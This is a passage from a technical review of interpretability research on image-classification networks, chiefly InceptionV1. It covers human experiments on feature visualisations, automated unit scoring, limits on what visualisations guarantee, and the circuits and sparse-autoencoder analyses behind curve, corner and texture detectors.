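Both studies used photographs that produced some of a channel's strongest responses. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the two-photograph task on 767 units (mostly whole channels) in nine networks, then made it harder. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

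People scored around 80 per cent on every network when the test images were the most extreme photographs and the references were also photographs. They did better with photographs than with synthetic images on every network where the researchers tried both. None of the newer designs was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. A layer's depth was a poor predictor of how well people did, except in two networks trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, where later layers were clearly easier than earlier ones.

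The harder version kept the same reference images but took the strong test image from the 99th percentile of activation and used a similarly less extreme weak one. This is a small change, because an image at the 99th percentile still activates the channel more than 99% of photographs do, although about 13,000 of ImageNet's training photographs activate it more. On the two networks tested this way, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on captioned images, accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and almost to chance when they were synthetic. The distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, so the researchers saw no sign that these images belonged to a separate mode of behaviour.

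This result is probably the strongest evidence against inferring a channel's function from a gallery of pictures. A picture of mesh may help identify the few photographs that activate the channel most, and be nearly useless for identifying the thousands that activate it strongly but not exceptionally.

### Scoring units without people

Human trials are too expensive to cover whole networks. By the 2023 team's estimate, testing all of the roughly seven thousand units in InceptionV1 would cost about 25,000 dollars. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program trained to rate how similar two images look to people. Call the strong test image $q^+$, the weak one $q^-$, and the two sets of references $E^+$ and $E^-$. The estimated chance of a correct answer is

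$$p=\sigma\Big(\alpha\big[s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)-s(q^-,E^+)+s(q^-,E^-)\big]\Big)$$

Here $s$ is the average similarity between a test image and a set of references, $\sigma$ maps the result into the range from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ is a constant fitted to a small part of the human data. The chance is high when the strong test image resembles the strong references and the weak one resembles the weak references. A unit's score is the average over 20 such trials.

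The scores correlate with the human ones at 0.80, close to the ceiling of 0.82 set by noise in the human data. They also predicted how well 236 new participants would do. The researchers picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each of two networks, and the participants did best on the first group and worst on the second.

They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. InceptionV1 was the most interpretable, which is a problem for the literature that relies heavily on it, because its pictures are likely to be clearer than those of a typical network. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have lower scores (a correlation of about −0.5). Scores also varied with depth, starting high, falling over the first fifth of the network, climbing steadily and dropping again in the last tenth. The large number of units lets the method detect patterns too faint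 for the earlier experiments, and this pattern doesn't suggest that the middle layers are especially easy to interpret. However, it pools hundreds of different designs, so it may not hold for any one of them.

These main results use photographs as references. In effect, the score measures how much a unit's top photographs look like one another and unlike its bottom ones. A channel whose top photographs are all fences gets a high score whether it responds to the mesh or to the corners in it.

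### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a comparable experiment with 174 participants and three networks. It compares the 2017 recipe with the newer method MACO and with showing no picture. Both the type of picture and the network significantly affected accuracy, so a score from one network may not carry over to another.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) report a control experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that raises a more serious problem for the earlier numbers. They repeated the 2023 task but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, number 25,000 out of 50,000, which carry almost no information about what activates the unit. People should therefore have scored 50 per cent, as they would by guessing. They scored 60.0 per cent on ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent on a vision transformer, apparently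 by using the weak references to rule out one of the two photographs.

The correction puts the transformer ahead of ResNet-50. People scored 80 per cent on the transformer and 83 per cent on ResNet-50, but those scores are about 26 and 23 points above their respective new baselines. Nobody has run the same control on InceptionV1. If its baseline is also near 60 per cent, the 72 per cent that people reached with synthetic images in the second experiment of 2020 is a modest gain. The baseline problem does not affect the single-reference scores of 65 and 73 per cent, because those trials included no weak references.

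Colin and colleagues therefore stopped asking people to choose between two images. In their first task, people see a MACO picture, nine photographs and heatmaps of where a feature is active, and then click where they expect the feature to be active in a new photograph. In their second, people describe the feature in words. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, features from an ordinary supervised transformer scored 86, and features from four newer general-purpose models scored between 71 and about 80. People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest clicking score, so people's confidence that they have understood a picture is a poor guide to whether they have understood it.

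Checking where in an image a feature is active would be a good way to tell texture detectors from corner detectors. A mesh detector should be active all over a fence, while a corner detector should be active only at the crossings. But the 2026 study tests only sparse-autoencoder features in the final layers of six transformers, not single channels in the middle layers of convolutional networks.

### Whether pictures and photographs activate the same channels

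Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, checked the pictures without using human predictions. If a synthetic image of a cat shows what the network detects in cats, it should activate much the same channels throughout the network as a photograph of a cat does.

They made pictures for the output units of InceptionV1 and passed them through the network alongside photographs. At each layer they compared two images by the rank correlation of their activations, which is high when the same parts of the layer respond most to both. Three averages matter here: $r_{\text{same}}$ for pairs of photographs from one class, $r_{\text{diff}}$ for pairs from different classes, and $r_{\text{vis}}$ for a synthetic image paired with photographs of its own class. The reported similarity is in effect

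$$\frac{r_{\text{vis}}-r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}}-r_{\text{diff}}}$$

A value of 1 means the synthetic cat resembles a photographed cat as much as two photographed cats resemble each other, and a value of 0 means it resembles a cat no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does.

The values stay near 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rise only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the pictures do not explain how the network processes natural images.

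The evidence from the earliest layers does not fully support that conclusion. Photographs of cats and of aeroplanes both contain edges in all directions, so we would not expect a synthetic cat to stand out in those layers, and the researchers accept that a good picture may differ from photographs in its low-level features. The result is more troubling in higher layers, where the network is supposed to be detecting parts such as paws and wings.

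For middle-layer textures, the main limitation is that the check used only pictures of output units. The researchers chose these units because each has a class label that identifies what it should respond to, while a channel in mixed3a has no label. The check therefore shows how pictures of whole classes activate the middle layers, but it does not test pictures made for the channels there. A direct test would take the picture of a mixed3a channel and compare its activations in the earlier layers with those of the photographs that activate the same channel most. This comparison would involve far fewer layers in which the activations could diverge, so the match could easily be closer.

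### What a maximum leaves open

The same paper also proves a limit on what any such picture can guarantee. A unit is a function $f$ that takes an image and returns an activation. A perfect visualisation would supply the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both values. The limit concerns how well someone can use those four facts to predict $f(x)$ for a new image $x$.

Always guessing the midpoint between the two values can never be wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no way of reading the pictures can guarantee anything better. For any unit, there is another with exactly the same highest and lowest images for which the prediction is off by at least half the range, that is

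$$\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

at some image. This still holds if one knows that the function is a neural network, or even a network fitted to training data in the usual way.

Two one-dimensional functions show why. Let $x$ measure how closely an image resembles a mesh, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (a perfect mesh). The first function rises slowly to 0.01 at $x=0.9$ and then steeply to 1. The second rises steeply to 0.99 at $x=0.1$ and then slowly to 1. Each is made of two straight lines, and a few rectified units can compute either. Both have their minimum at 0 and their maximum at 1, so minimizing and maximizing them gives the same two pictures. But for a loosely woven basket at $x=0.5$, the first function returns about 0.006 and the second about 0.994. A channel that computes the first responds strongly only to near-perfect mesh, while one that computes the second responds strongly to almost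 anything slightly mesh-like.

A second theorem covers the easier question of whether $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. For neural networks, even this answer can't be guaranteed without strong assumptions, such as knowing that the activation changes very slowly as the image changes. Adversarial examples suggest that activations in ordinary image networks can change much faster than that.

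The theorems show that the pictures cannot be guaranteed to predict activations, but they do not show that the pictures usually mislead. Functions for which such predictions fail exist mathematically, though training may seldom produce them. In the 2020 experiments, people predicted InceptionV1's activations from synthetic images better than chance, so the pictures carry information about that network. The steep drop at the 99th percentile, however, is the kind of failure the theorems allow.

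Researchers who use the pictures can also reply that they seldom use them alone. They compare the pictures with dataset examples, which fill in the range between the two extremes, and with the weights, which the theorems treat as unknown. Someone with the weights of a small detector can work out its response to any image. Studies of InceptionV1's curve detectors combine several such kinds of evidence. Geirhos and colleagues similarly advise using the pictures to explore and form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always looking at dataset examples as well. They also show that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes.

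The benefit of the combination is less certain than the advice suggests. In one condition of the 2021 occlusion study, people saw five photographs and four synthetic images side by side, and they did no better than with either kind alone. None of the experiments gave participants the weights, so the most promising part of the reply has not been tested on people.

### Reading a picture that looks like a texture

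If a gallery shows a mesh for a channel in mixed3a, a reader can safely infer that some mesh-like image activates the channel strongly, since the search found one. The reader can also reasonably expect the photographs that activate the channel most strongly to share something with the picture, such as line spacing, orientation or colour.

The mesh doesn't show that the channel needs the repetition, because the optimisation can repeat a single corner until it looks like cloth. It does something similar with whole objects. Görgün and colleagues found highly repetitive patterns when they used the 2017 recipe and MACO to visualise ImageNet classes, most of which are objects, not textures. The mesh also doesn't show what a moderate activation means, or whether the channel responds to something quite unlike a mesh as well. Before calling the channel a mesh detector, a researcher would at least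 want to know how the activation changes when the wires are unevenly spaced, and when only one crossing is left.

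## Tracing how corners, curves and textures are assembled from edges

A corner detector and a mesh detector can give rise to the same picture, but their weights differ. Suppose a layer has one channel for horizontal edges, $h$, and one for vertical edges, $v$, each giving 1 where its edge is present and 0 elsewhere. A corner unit in the next layer adds the horizontal response at a place A to the vertical response at a place B, and subtracts a constant:

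$$\text{corner}=\max(0,\;h_A+v_B-1.2)$$

A simple texture unit adds up both responses at both places:

$$\text{texture}=h_A+v_A+h_B+v_B$$

| Edges in the image | Corner unit | Texture unit |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal at A, vertical at B | 0.8 | 2 |
| Vertical at A, horizontal at B | 0 | 2 |
| Horizontal at A only | 0 | 1 |
| Horizontal at both A and B | 0 | 2 |

The corner unit and the texture unit take their input from the same two channels, but swapping the two edges turns the corner unit off and does not affect the texture unit.

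Neither unit detects its feature very reliably. The texture unit counts edges, so a pair of parallel stripes scores as high as a piece of mesh. Reweighting the two channels doesn't help as long as each has the same weight at every place, because two edges of the more heavily weighted orientation always score at least as high as one of each. With only these two inputs, a unit that responds to mesh wherever it lies, but not to stripes, needs at least one more layer. In the corner unit, a strong response to one edge can make up for a missing one. For example, a high-contrast horizontal edge that gives 2 at A produces an output of 0.8 even without a vertical edge. Real shape units in InceptionV1 also respond moderately to incomplete versions of their shape.

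### Reading the weights between layers

Each weight between two convolutional layers connects one input channel to one output channel at one relative position, so the weights for any such pair of channels form a small grid, often 3×3 or 5×5. Activity at a position raises the output if the weight there is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. The corner unit's grid for horizontal edges has a positive weight only at A, and its grid for vertical edges has one only at B. The texture unit's grids are positive everywhere.

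Readers can interpret the grids only if they know what the input channels respond to. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) labels each channel with its feature visualisation, much as a programmer names the variables in an unfamiliar program. A wrong label leads to a wrong reading of the next layer, so the method is only as reliable as the feature visualisations unless other evidence supports the labels.

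There are also too many weights to look at. A single channel in conv2d2 has 576, nine for each of 64 input channels. Researchers usually study the largest weights and leave the many small ones unexamined, and Voss and her colleagues say they don't know how much the small ones matter.

In mixed3a and mixed3b, many filters come in two steps. A 1×1 convolution first squeezes the input into a few channels, and a 3×3 or 5×5 convolution then combines them. The squeezed channels are often hard to interpret, so researchers multiply the two sets of weights together and skip over them:

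$$W_{ji}(u,v)=\sum_m B_{jm}(u,v)\,A_{mi}$$

Here $A_{mi}$ is the weight from input channel $i$ to squeezed channel $m$, and $B_{jm}(u,v)$ is the weight from squeezed channel $m$ to output channel $j$ at relative position $(u,v)$. The same multiplication can link layers further apart, but it leaves out the rectification between them, which sometimes matters a lot.

### Corners and textures from one convolution

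*Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) uses *circuit* to mean a set of channels and the weights that connect them. Olah, Cammarata and their colleagues at OpenAI traced many such circuits through the first five layers of InceptionV1.

The first layer, conv2d0, consists mostly of colour-contrast channels and *Gabor filters*, small striped patches that respond to edges at one orientation and one offset. Gabor filters tend to come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other. If $d$ is the brightness on the right of an edge minus the brightness on the left, one filter of the pair gives $\max(0,d)$ and the other gives $\max(0,-d)$. The next layer, conv2d1, is a 1×1 convolution, so it cannot arrange anything in space. But it can add the pair together:

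$$\max(0,d)+\max(0,-d)=|d|$$

The sum responds to the edge whichever side is brighter. Adding several filters with similar orientations and different offsets also makes the channel tolerate small shifts of the edge. This discards information about position, as a texture detector must, but only over a few pixels. The feature map still records roughly where each edge is, and conv2d2 can use those positions.

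Conv2d2, a 3×3 convolution, has units for lines, tiny curves and corners, as well as for diverging lines and one very small circle. The last two closely resemble the swapped edges in the toy calculation. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes how both take input from the same line-like channels in conv2d1. The circle unit has positive weights for horizontal edges above and below its centre and for vertical edges to the left and right. The diverging-lines unit has the reverse, with vertical edges above and below and horizontal edges at the sides. A unit that added up the edges without regard to position could not tell the two patterns apart.

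The texture detectors in conv2d2, which respond to hatching and to fine or coarse patterns, use the same inputs as the detectors for these shapes. The researchers could trace at least some of the texture detectors' responses to how the weights arrange edges in space. Corner and texture detectors can appear in the same layer because a texture unit like the one in the table needs no more layers than a corner unit.

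A straight line looks the same after half a turn, so a family of line detectors needs to cover only 180 degrees of rotation, while hatching with strokes in two perpendicular directions repeats every 90 degrees. Line detectors also use colour. A horizontal line detector gets positive input when the colour changes from above the line to below it, whatever the two hues, and negative input when the colour changes from left to right.

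### Triangles that serve as edge detectors

Mixed3a detects more complicated shapes. Some channels combine the small curves and the tiny circle from conv2d2 into detectors for small circles and eyes. Others combine lines into triangles.

The weights from the triangle detectors to the following layer suggest that later channels often use them, and other units for angles, simply as detectors of several edges at once, or combine them with many other units to detect convex boundaries. Their pictures alone would suggest a step towards recognising objects with triangular parts. A triangle activates these units most, but the next layer may get little more from them than the presence of edges in particular directions.

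The label "corner" can be misleading because it usually comes from the image that activates a unit most strongly. A unit can have position-dependent weights and respond best to a corner, yet contribute to later layers mainly as a rough count of edges. Determining its role requires examining its outgoing weights as well as its incoming ones.

### Edges made from textures

Mixed3a also has fifteen unexpected channels that respond to a fine pattern on one side of the receptive field and a coarse or smooth one on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) gives examples from ImageNet, such as the lattice of a microphone or the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head against a blurred background. The channels also respond where there is no object boundary, as in the text of a watermark or the brushed metal of an MP3 player beside its shiny screen.

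To test the description, the researchers drew artificial images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, and varied the direction of the change and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each channel responded to a limited range of directions, and together the channels covered every direction.

The weights explain how. Fifteen channels, each with a grid for every channel in conv2d2, make a long list of grids, but nearly all the large ones fall into two groups. One group of conv2d2 channels responds to fine textures and the other to coarse ones, and every high-low detector uses the same two groups in a different spatial arrangement. Write $H$ for the total response of the fine-texture group and $L$ for the coarse-texture group. A simplified detector for "fine on the left, coarse on the right" is

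$$\max(0,\;D),\qquad D=H_{\text{left}}-H_{\text{right}}+L_{\text{right}}-L_{\text{left}}$$

If the fine texture is on the left, the coarse one is on the right, and each response is 1, then $D$ is 2. Swapping the textures changes $D$ to −2, which rectification sets to 0. If the same fine texture covers both sides, the terms cancel and the output is also 0.

This channel has the same structure as the corner unit, except that it combines textures from conv2d2 into a kind of edge. This reverses the usual order from edges to textures. The channel doesn't respond to a texture that fills its receptive field, although a gallery might well label it a texture detector because its picture is full of texture.

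To check that the two groups were real, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the whole set of grids with a few shared patterns. This gave two factors, each a combination of conv2d2 channels, which they tested on artificial patterns. One factor responded to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, and neither depended much on orientation. InceptionV1 might have made the factors unusually easy to find, because its 1×1 convolution forces the input to mixed3a through a few channels. However, the same two factors appeared in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, including in networks without that bottleneck. Individual high-low detectors also appeared in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through each network.

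### Boundaries and partings

The most important use of the high-low detectors is in the next layer, mixed3b, where eight of the twenty channels with the largest weights from them detect boundaries of some kind. Channel 345, for instance, responds to vertical boundaries between objects. It combines high-low detectors with detectors for edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines, so it can respond to a boundary that one kind of detector alone would miss.

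It also doesn't matter to channel 345 which side has the finer texture. It adds together detectors that face in opposite directions, which repeats the trick from conv2d1:

$$\max(0,D)+\max(0,-D)=|D|$$

Multiplying out the weights is misleading in this case. Voss and colleagues point out that a fine texture can raise or lower the boundary detector's response, depending on the rest of the image, but that these two effects cancel in the calculation. Without the two rectifications, the sum becomes $D-D=0$, and the fine-texture channels in conv2d2 appear to have no effect on the detector.

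The oriented fur detectors, another group in mixed3b, respond to fur or hair that parts, as on the top of a head. They take input from mixed3a channels that respond to rudimentary fur, with weights that favor strands converging in a particular way. An unparted coat would contain the same fur in the wrong arrangement. Because these channels depend on where the differently oriented strands lie, the name "fur detector" is misleading if it suggests a pure texture detector.

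Many other channels in mixed3b have no good description. Some seem to partly detect animal parts but also respond to many other things. In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah estimated that the team understood about 80 per cent of early vision. The team had studied a few families for months but many other channels for only minutes. The well-known circuits come from the 80 per cent that the team understood, so the rest may work differently.

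### Ten curve detectors under close examination

The most thorough test concerns ten channels in mixed3b, each of which seems to respond to curves facing a different direction. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues published a long series of experiments on these channels in 2020. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), they explained the channels' weights and built an artificial version. The channels respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and respond more strongly when the colours on the curve's two sides differ. They also respond a little to short lines sticking out at right angles, like the teeth of a comb, for reasons that remain unsettled.

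Feature visualisation produced curves every time, even when the researchers added a term that rewards variety. To cover moderate activations as well, they sampled photographs from across the full activation range of channel 379. The strongest activations came from curves that matched the visualisation. Weaker ones came from curves that were too flat or slightly off in direction. Photographs near the threshold mostly showed straight lines or no arcs, and the most negative values before rectification came from curves facing more than 45 degrees away.

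Cammarata then labelled more than 800 of these photographs, without seeing their activations, as showing a curve, an imperfect curve, a curve facing the wrong way or something unrelated. The labels matched the activations well. But channel 379 is active only about 11 per cent of the time, and usually weakly. Strong activations are so rare that most of the photographs containing curves would activate the channel weakly or not at all.

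Whether this counts against the channel depends on how much weak activations matter. The researchers weighted each activation by its size, so that a value of 200 occurring once counts as much as a value of 20 occurring ten times. Curves and imperfect curves then accounted for only 55 per cent of the channel's total activity. The researchers attribute much of the rest to labelling mistakes, because when they traced the activations back to mixed3a, many "unrelated" photographs turned out to contain faint curves. This defence is slightly circular, because the mixed3a channels that feed a curve detector mostly detect lines and smaller curves. An image synthesised from their contributions is therefore likely to show curves whether or not a person would see one in the photograph.

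Artificial drawings avoid the labelling problem. The researchers drew curves in every direction and over a wide range of radii, and measured the channels' responses. Some simple drawings produced activations 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Filling the shape or changing its colour made little difference. The channels responded to curves with a wide range of radii. They also responded partially to straight edges in a narrow range of directions, as one might expect, since a straight line resembles a very flat curve.

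The curve channels also responded partially to sharp angles. An angle activated a channel when either of its sides lay along the preferred curve, and most strongly when both did. Gradually rounding off the angle raised the activation. So the channels prefer curves to corners, but the preference is a matter of degree. The drawings also exposed a weakness, because barely visible changes in direction or radius sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations.

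In another test, rotating a photograph that activated one channel made that channel's activation fade and the neighbouring channel's rise. Together, the ten channels covered most of the 360 degrees of rotation, with some gaps.

### How the network builds a curve

The curve detectors in mixed3b take most of their input from line detectors and less selective curve detectors in mixed3a, which in turn depend on detectors for lines and tiny curves in conv2d2. The 5×5 grid of weights connecting an early curve detector to a later one that faces the same way has a band of positive values in the shape of the curve, so the later unit gets a positive contribution wherever a small curve lies along the tangent of the larger one. If the early detector faces the opposite way, the weights along the band are negative.

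The negative weights matter because curve detectors in conv2d2 and mixed3a respond to curves in their preferred direction and, more weakly, to curves rotated 180 degrees. This weaker response is absent in mixed3b, plausibly because opposing curves inhibit the detectors there.

The weights also rotate with the detectors, so if one curve detector is turned 90 degrees from another, its weight grids are roughly the other's turned by the same angle. The same explanation therefore applies to the whole family. Later layers reuse this design at a larger scale. They have detectors for circles, which are made of curves that bend around a common centre, and for the shape made when the same curves face away from the centre.

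The researchers built a version by hand, using a short Python program to set the weights of an empty network according to their account of the circuit, without training it or copying the original. The network had hundreds of channels over five layers and around 50,000 weights. Its curve detectors approximated the original ones over a range of radii and directions but, unlike the originals, could not handle varied colours and textures.

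Building a working curve detector by hand is a much stricter test of the account than recognising a curve in a picture, since a vague or mistaken account would not have produced one. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) takes the resemblance between the hand-built and original circuits as evidence that the researchers had correctly identified how the original is organised, which seems a little strong. Two circuits can respond alike to drawings of curves and differ inside, and the hand-built version's trouble with colour and texture suggests that a fair part of the learned weights does something the simple account omits. The argument therefore also depends on the reading of the original weights, which do have the predicted layout.

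Olah and colleagues show curve detectors similar to InceptionV1's in AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNetV2-50, though they describe their evidence for this as anecdotal. In a more deliberate test, they trained a network in which half the channels had to exist in sixteen rotated copies. It classified images badly because it hadn't been tuned, but it learned its own versions of the curve, boundary and oriented-fur detectors. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traced a similar sequence in a vision transformer, which combines line detectors into a simple curve detector and then combines lines and curves into a more complex one. Building curves from lines therefore doesn't require convolution, at least in that transformer.

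### Curves that no single channel detects

The gaps between the ten curve detectors are puzzling, because curves in the missing directions are presumably as useful to a classifier as any others. *Polysemantic neurons*, units that respond strongly to several unrelated patterns, are part of the explanation. The best-known example is channel 55 of mixed4e, which responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. The "double curve" detectors in mixed3b are a milder case. They respond to curves facing in two quite different directions and partly fill the gaps.

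Channels that respond to several patterns make weights hard to interpret. If a channel with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues suspected that networks mix patterns to use fewer channels, and called this *superposition*. They had found a channel in mixed4c that detected cars and little else, while the next layer spread the car information over several channels that mainly detected dogs. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear at the same place. If networks mix patterns like this, some patterns may have no channel of their own, and examining channels one by one would miss them.

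Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for these patterns with a sparse autoencoder. Let $x$ be the list of activations at one position, $b$ a constant, $d_i$ the learned directions and $f_i(x)$ their strengths, which are never negative. Training adjusts the directions to minimise

$$\Big\lVert x-b-\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

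The first term of the autoencoder's training loss is the error in the reconstructed activations. The second penalizes every direction in use, so that only a few are active at a time. Gorton sampled ten positions from each ImageNet training image, favouring strong activations, and trained on five billion samples. For mixed3b, the autoencoder had eight times as many directions as there were channels in the part of the layer studied.

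Some of the learned features closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to curves in directions between those of the known detectors, filling several of the gaps. The network therefore already represented those curves as combinations of channels.

Gorton also decomposed channel 359, one of the double-curve detectors. It contributed mainly to three features: one for each of the two curve directions and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the method and retrained with larger values of $\lambda$. The double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew.

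The formula helps to explain why. It penalises each feature by the length of its contribution, and two contributions that add up to an activation are together at least as long as a single contribution equal to it. A higher penalty therefore favours a separate direction for each kind of curve, provided that each kind produces activations in its own direction. The result is decent evidence that channel 359 mixes two curves, but it also shows that the list of features depends partly on how large a penalty the researcher chooses.

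Gorton presents these as examples from an early study, without a systematic count. InceptionV1 has side-by-side filters, known as branches, and the main experiments covered only the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, assuming that each feature would stay within one branch. Later runs on the whole layer showed that many features spread across several branches, although the curve features were among the most concentrated, with up to about 80 per cent of their positive weights in the 5×5 branch. The curve results therefore still hold, but studying one branch at a time probably misses other features. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on whole layers from mixed4a to mixed4e and found features for animals in particular positions concentrated in the 5×5 branches.

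### One block for every direction

Sparse autoencoders are also biased, because each feature is a single direction, so they can describe a continuous range of curves only by dividing it into slices. By the same argument about lengths, adding another direction between two existing ones lets the autoencoder describe the curves in between more compactly. A larger autoencoder would therefore probably find more "curve detectors", with no natural limit on their number.

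Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replaced single directions with blocks of them. Their method rewrites an activation as

$$x\approx\sum_{g\in S} z_g D_g$$

where $S$ is a small set of active blocks, $D_g$ holds the directions in block $g$, and $z_g$ is a list of coordinates, one for each direction. The size of $z_g$ indicates how strongly the pattern is present, and the individual coordinates indicate which version of it. The method limits the number of active blocks but lets the coordinates within each one vary freely. With one direction per block, it would be a kind of sparse autoencoder.

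In InceptionV1, a single block with 16 dimensions stayed active for curves in every direction and reconstructed the whole family. To see how the block encodes direction, the researchers turned an artificial curve through a full circle and recorded the block's contribution, $m(\theta)$, at every angle $\theta$. The contribution returns to its starting point after 360 degrees, so it can be written as a sum of waves around its average:

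$$m(\theta)-\bar m=\sum_{\omega\ge 1}\big(p_\omega\cos\omega\theta+q_\omega\sin\omega\theta\big)$$

The wave with $\omega=1$, which completes one cycle per turn, accounted for 59 per cent of the variance. The wave with $\omega=2$, which repeats every 180 degrees, accounted for 18 per cent, and the wave with $\omega=3$, which repeats every 120 degrees, accounted for 12 per cent. Faster waves together accounted for the remaining 11 per cent.

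A single curve detector can emerge from these waves by simple addition. Suppose a unit adds up the three waves in proportion to their amplitudes, which are the square roots of their variances, and all three peak at its preferred direction:

$$a(t)=\cos t+0.55\cos 2t+0.45\cos 3t$$

Here $t$ is the angle between the curve and the preferred direction. At $t=0$ the activation is 2. With all three waves, a curve 45 degrees off produces 19 per cent of the maximum, compared with 71 per cent with only the first wave. On the opposite side of the circle the sum is negative, so rectification removes it. Shifting the waves gives another unit with the same profile and a different preferred direction. A unit that used only the wave with $\omega=2$ would respond equally to a curve and its opposite, which Fel and colleagues suggest is why some units' responses repeat every 180 degrees.

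They conclude that neurons and sparse-autoencoder features both split one continuous structure into pieces. This is convincing for the autoencoder features, since the splitting follows from the method, but it is less clear that the block is more fundamental than the ten neurons. As the researchers acknowledge, any closed loop can be written as a sum of waves. Their results were far from those of a random baseline, but a ring of evenly spaced units with identical, bump-shaped responses would also put most of its variance in the slowest waves. The pattern of 59, 18 and 12 per cent therefore fits both a set of ordinary curve detectors and a code built from waves.

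The block describes which curves the activations can distinguish, but the individual channels also matter because they determine how the network computes with them. InceptionV1 rectifies each channel separately, so the point at which channel 379's output drops to zero affects what the next layer receives.

It is hard to defend a fixed number of curve detectors, because the same activations contain ten when counted by clean channels, more when counted by sparse features, and one when counted by blocks. It is also risky to read a moderate activation as a faint curve, because it may come from a clear curve 30 degrees away from the unit's preferred orientation. Telling the two apart requires checking the neighbouring units.

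Corner detectors may also need to be treated as a family. A corner has a direction, like a curve, and also an opening angle, so a full family would vary in at least two ways. The unit that computes $\max(0,h_A+v_B-1.2)$ would be one sample from that family, for right angles facing one way. Fel and colleagues analysed only curves in InceptionV1, so this is a conjecture. If true, it would help explain why later layers often use angle units in groups, as detectors of several edges, even though each unit's picture shows a definite shape.

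## Telling a texture unit from a shape unit

A unit's weights can reveal whether it depends on where edges lie, but measuring its responses is quicker than reading the weights. If researchers shift a unit's preferred pattern within its receptive field, the activation should barely change for a texture unit but fall sharply for a corner unit. To run this test on hundreds of units, they need a definition of texture that a computer can apply.

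### Texture as a list of averages

*A Parametric Texture Model based on Joint Statistics of Complex Wavelet Coefficients* (Portilla and Simoncelli, 2000) treats a texture as a homogeneous random field, a rule for generating random images whose probabilities are the same at every position. Gravel fits this definition well, since a given arrangement of stones is equally likely to appear in any patch, but a portrait doesn't, because the eyes are nearly always above the mouth.

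Their model builds on a conjecture by the vision researcher Béla Julesz. It holds that there is a fixed list of measurements, $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$, such that two textures look alike to people whenever they agree on the average of every measurement:

$$E[\phi_k(X)]=E[\phi_k(Y)]\ \text{for every } k \;\Rightarrow\; X \text{ and } Y \text{ look alike}$$

Julesz first looked for such measurements by counting how often each combination of brightnesses occurs in small groups of pixels. He and his colleagues proposed that pairs of pixels would be enough. They later refuted this by constructing textures with the same statistics for all pairs, and even triples, of pixels that still look plainly different.

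Portilla and Simoncelli used striped filters at four scales and four orientations, and described each texture with 710 numbers. Some of the numbers measure the spread of brightness, and others how strongly the image repeats itself over short distances. A third group measures which filters respond strongly together at neighbouring positions, orientations and scales. The rest compare fine filters with coarse ones, which helps to tell a line from an edge. To test the list, they adjusted random noise until its 710 numbers matched those of a real texture, then looked at the result. When they left out any one group, some textures came out wrong. Without the third group, for instance, high-contrast spots no longer lined up into edges.

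Hundreds of synthetic images that look right make it plausible that the list is complete, but a single one that looks wrong is nearly conclusive evidence that the list lacks something.

The third group of numbers captures corners as well as edges, so a texture can be made of corners. An image with corners scattered evenly across it is a texture by this definition because no corner has to be in a particular place.

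### The Gram matrix by hand

Gatys and colleagues replaced the hand-picked list of measurements with a single kind, the sums of products that make up the Gram matrix. A layer with only four positions and two channels, one for horizontal edges and one for vertical edges, is enough to show what these sums preserve.

| Channel | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
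| Horizontal edges | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Vertical edges | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplied by itself position by position, the horizontal channel gives 4 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 5. The vertical channel with itself gives 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, and the two channels together give 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, so

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}5&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Reversing the order of the positions turns the rows into 0, 1, 0, 2 and 0, 1, 1, 0. The matrix stays the same because the sums contain the same products in a different order. Rearranging only one row can change the matrix. If the vertical row becomes 1, 1, 0, 0 and the horizontal row keeps its original order, the products of the two channels add up to 2 instead of 1. The matrix therefore depends on how strongly the two kinds of edge coincide, but not on what lies next to them.

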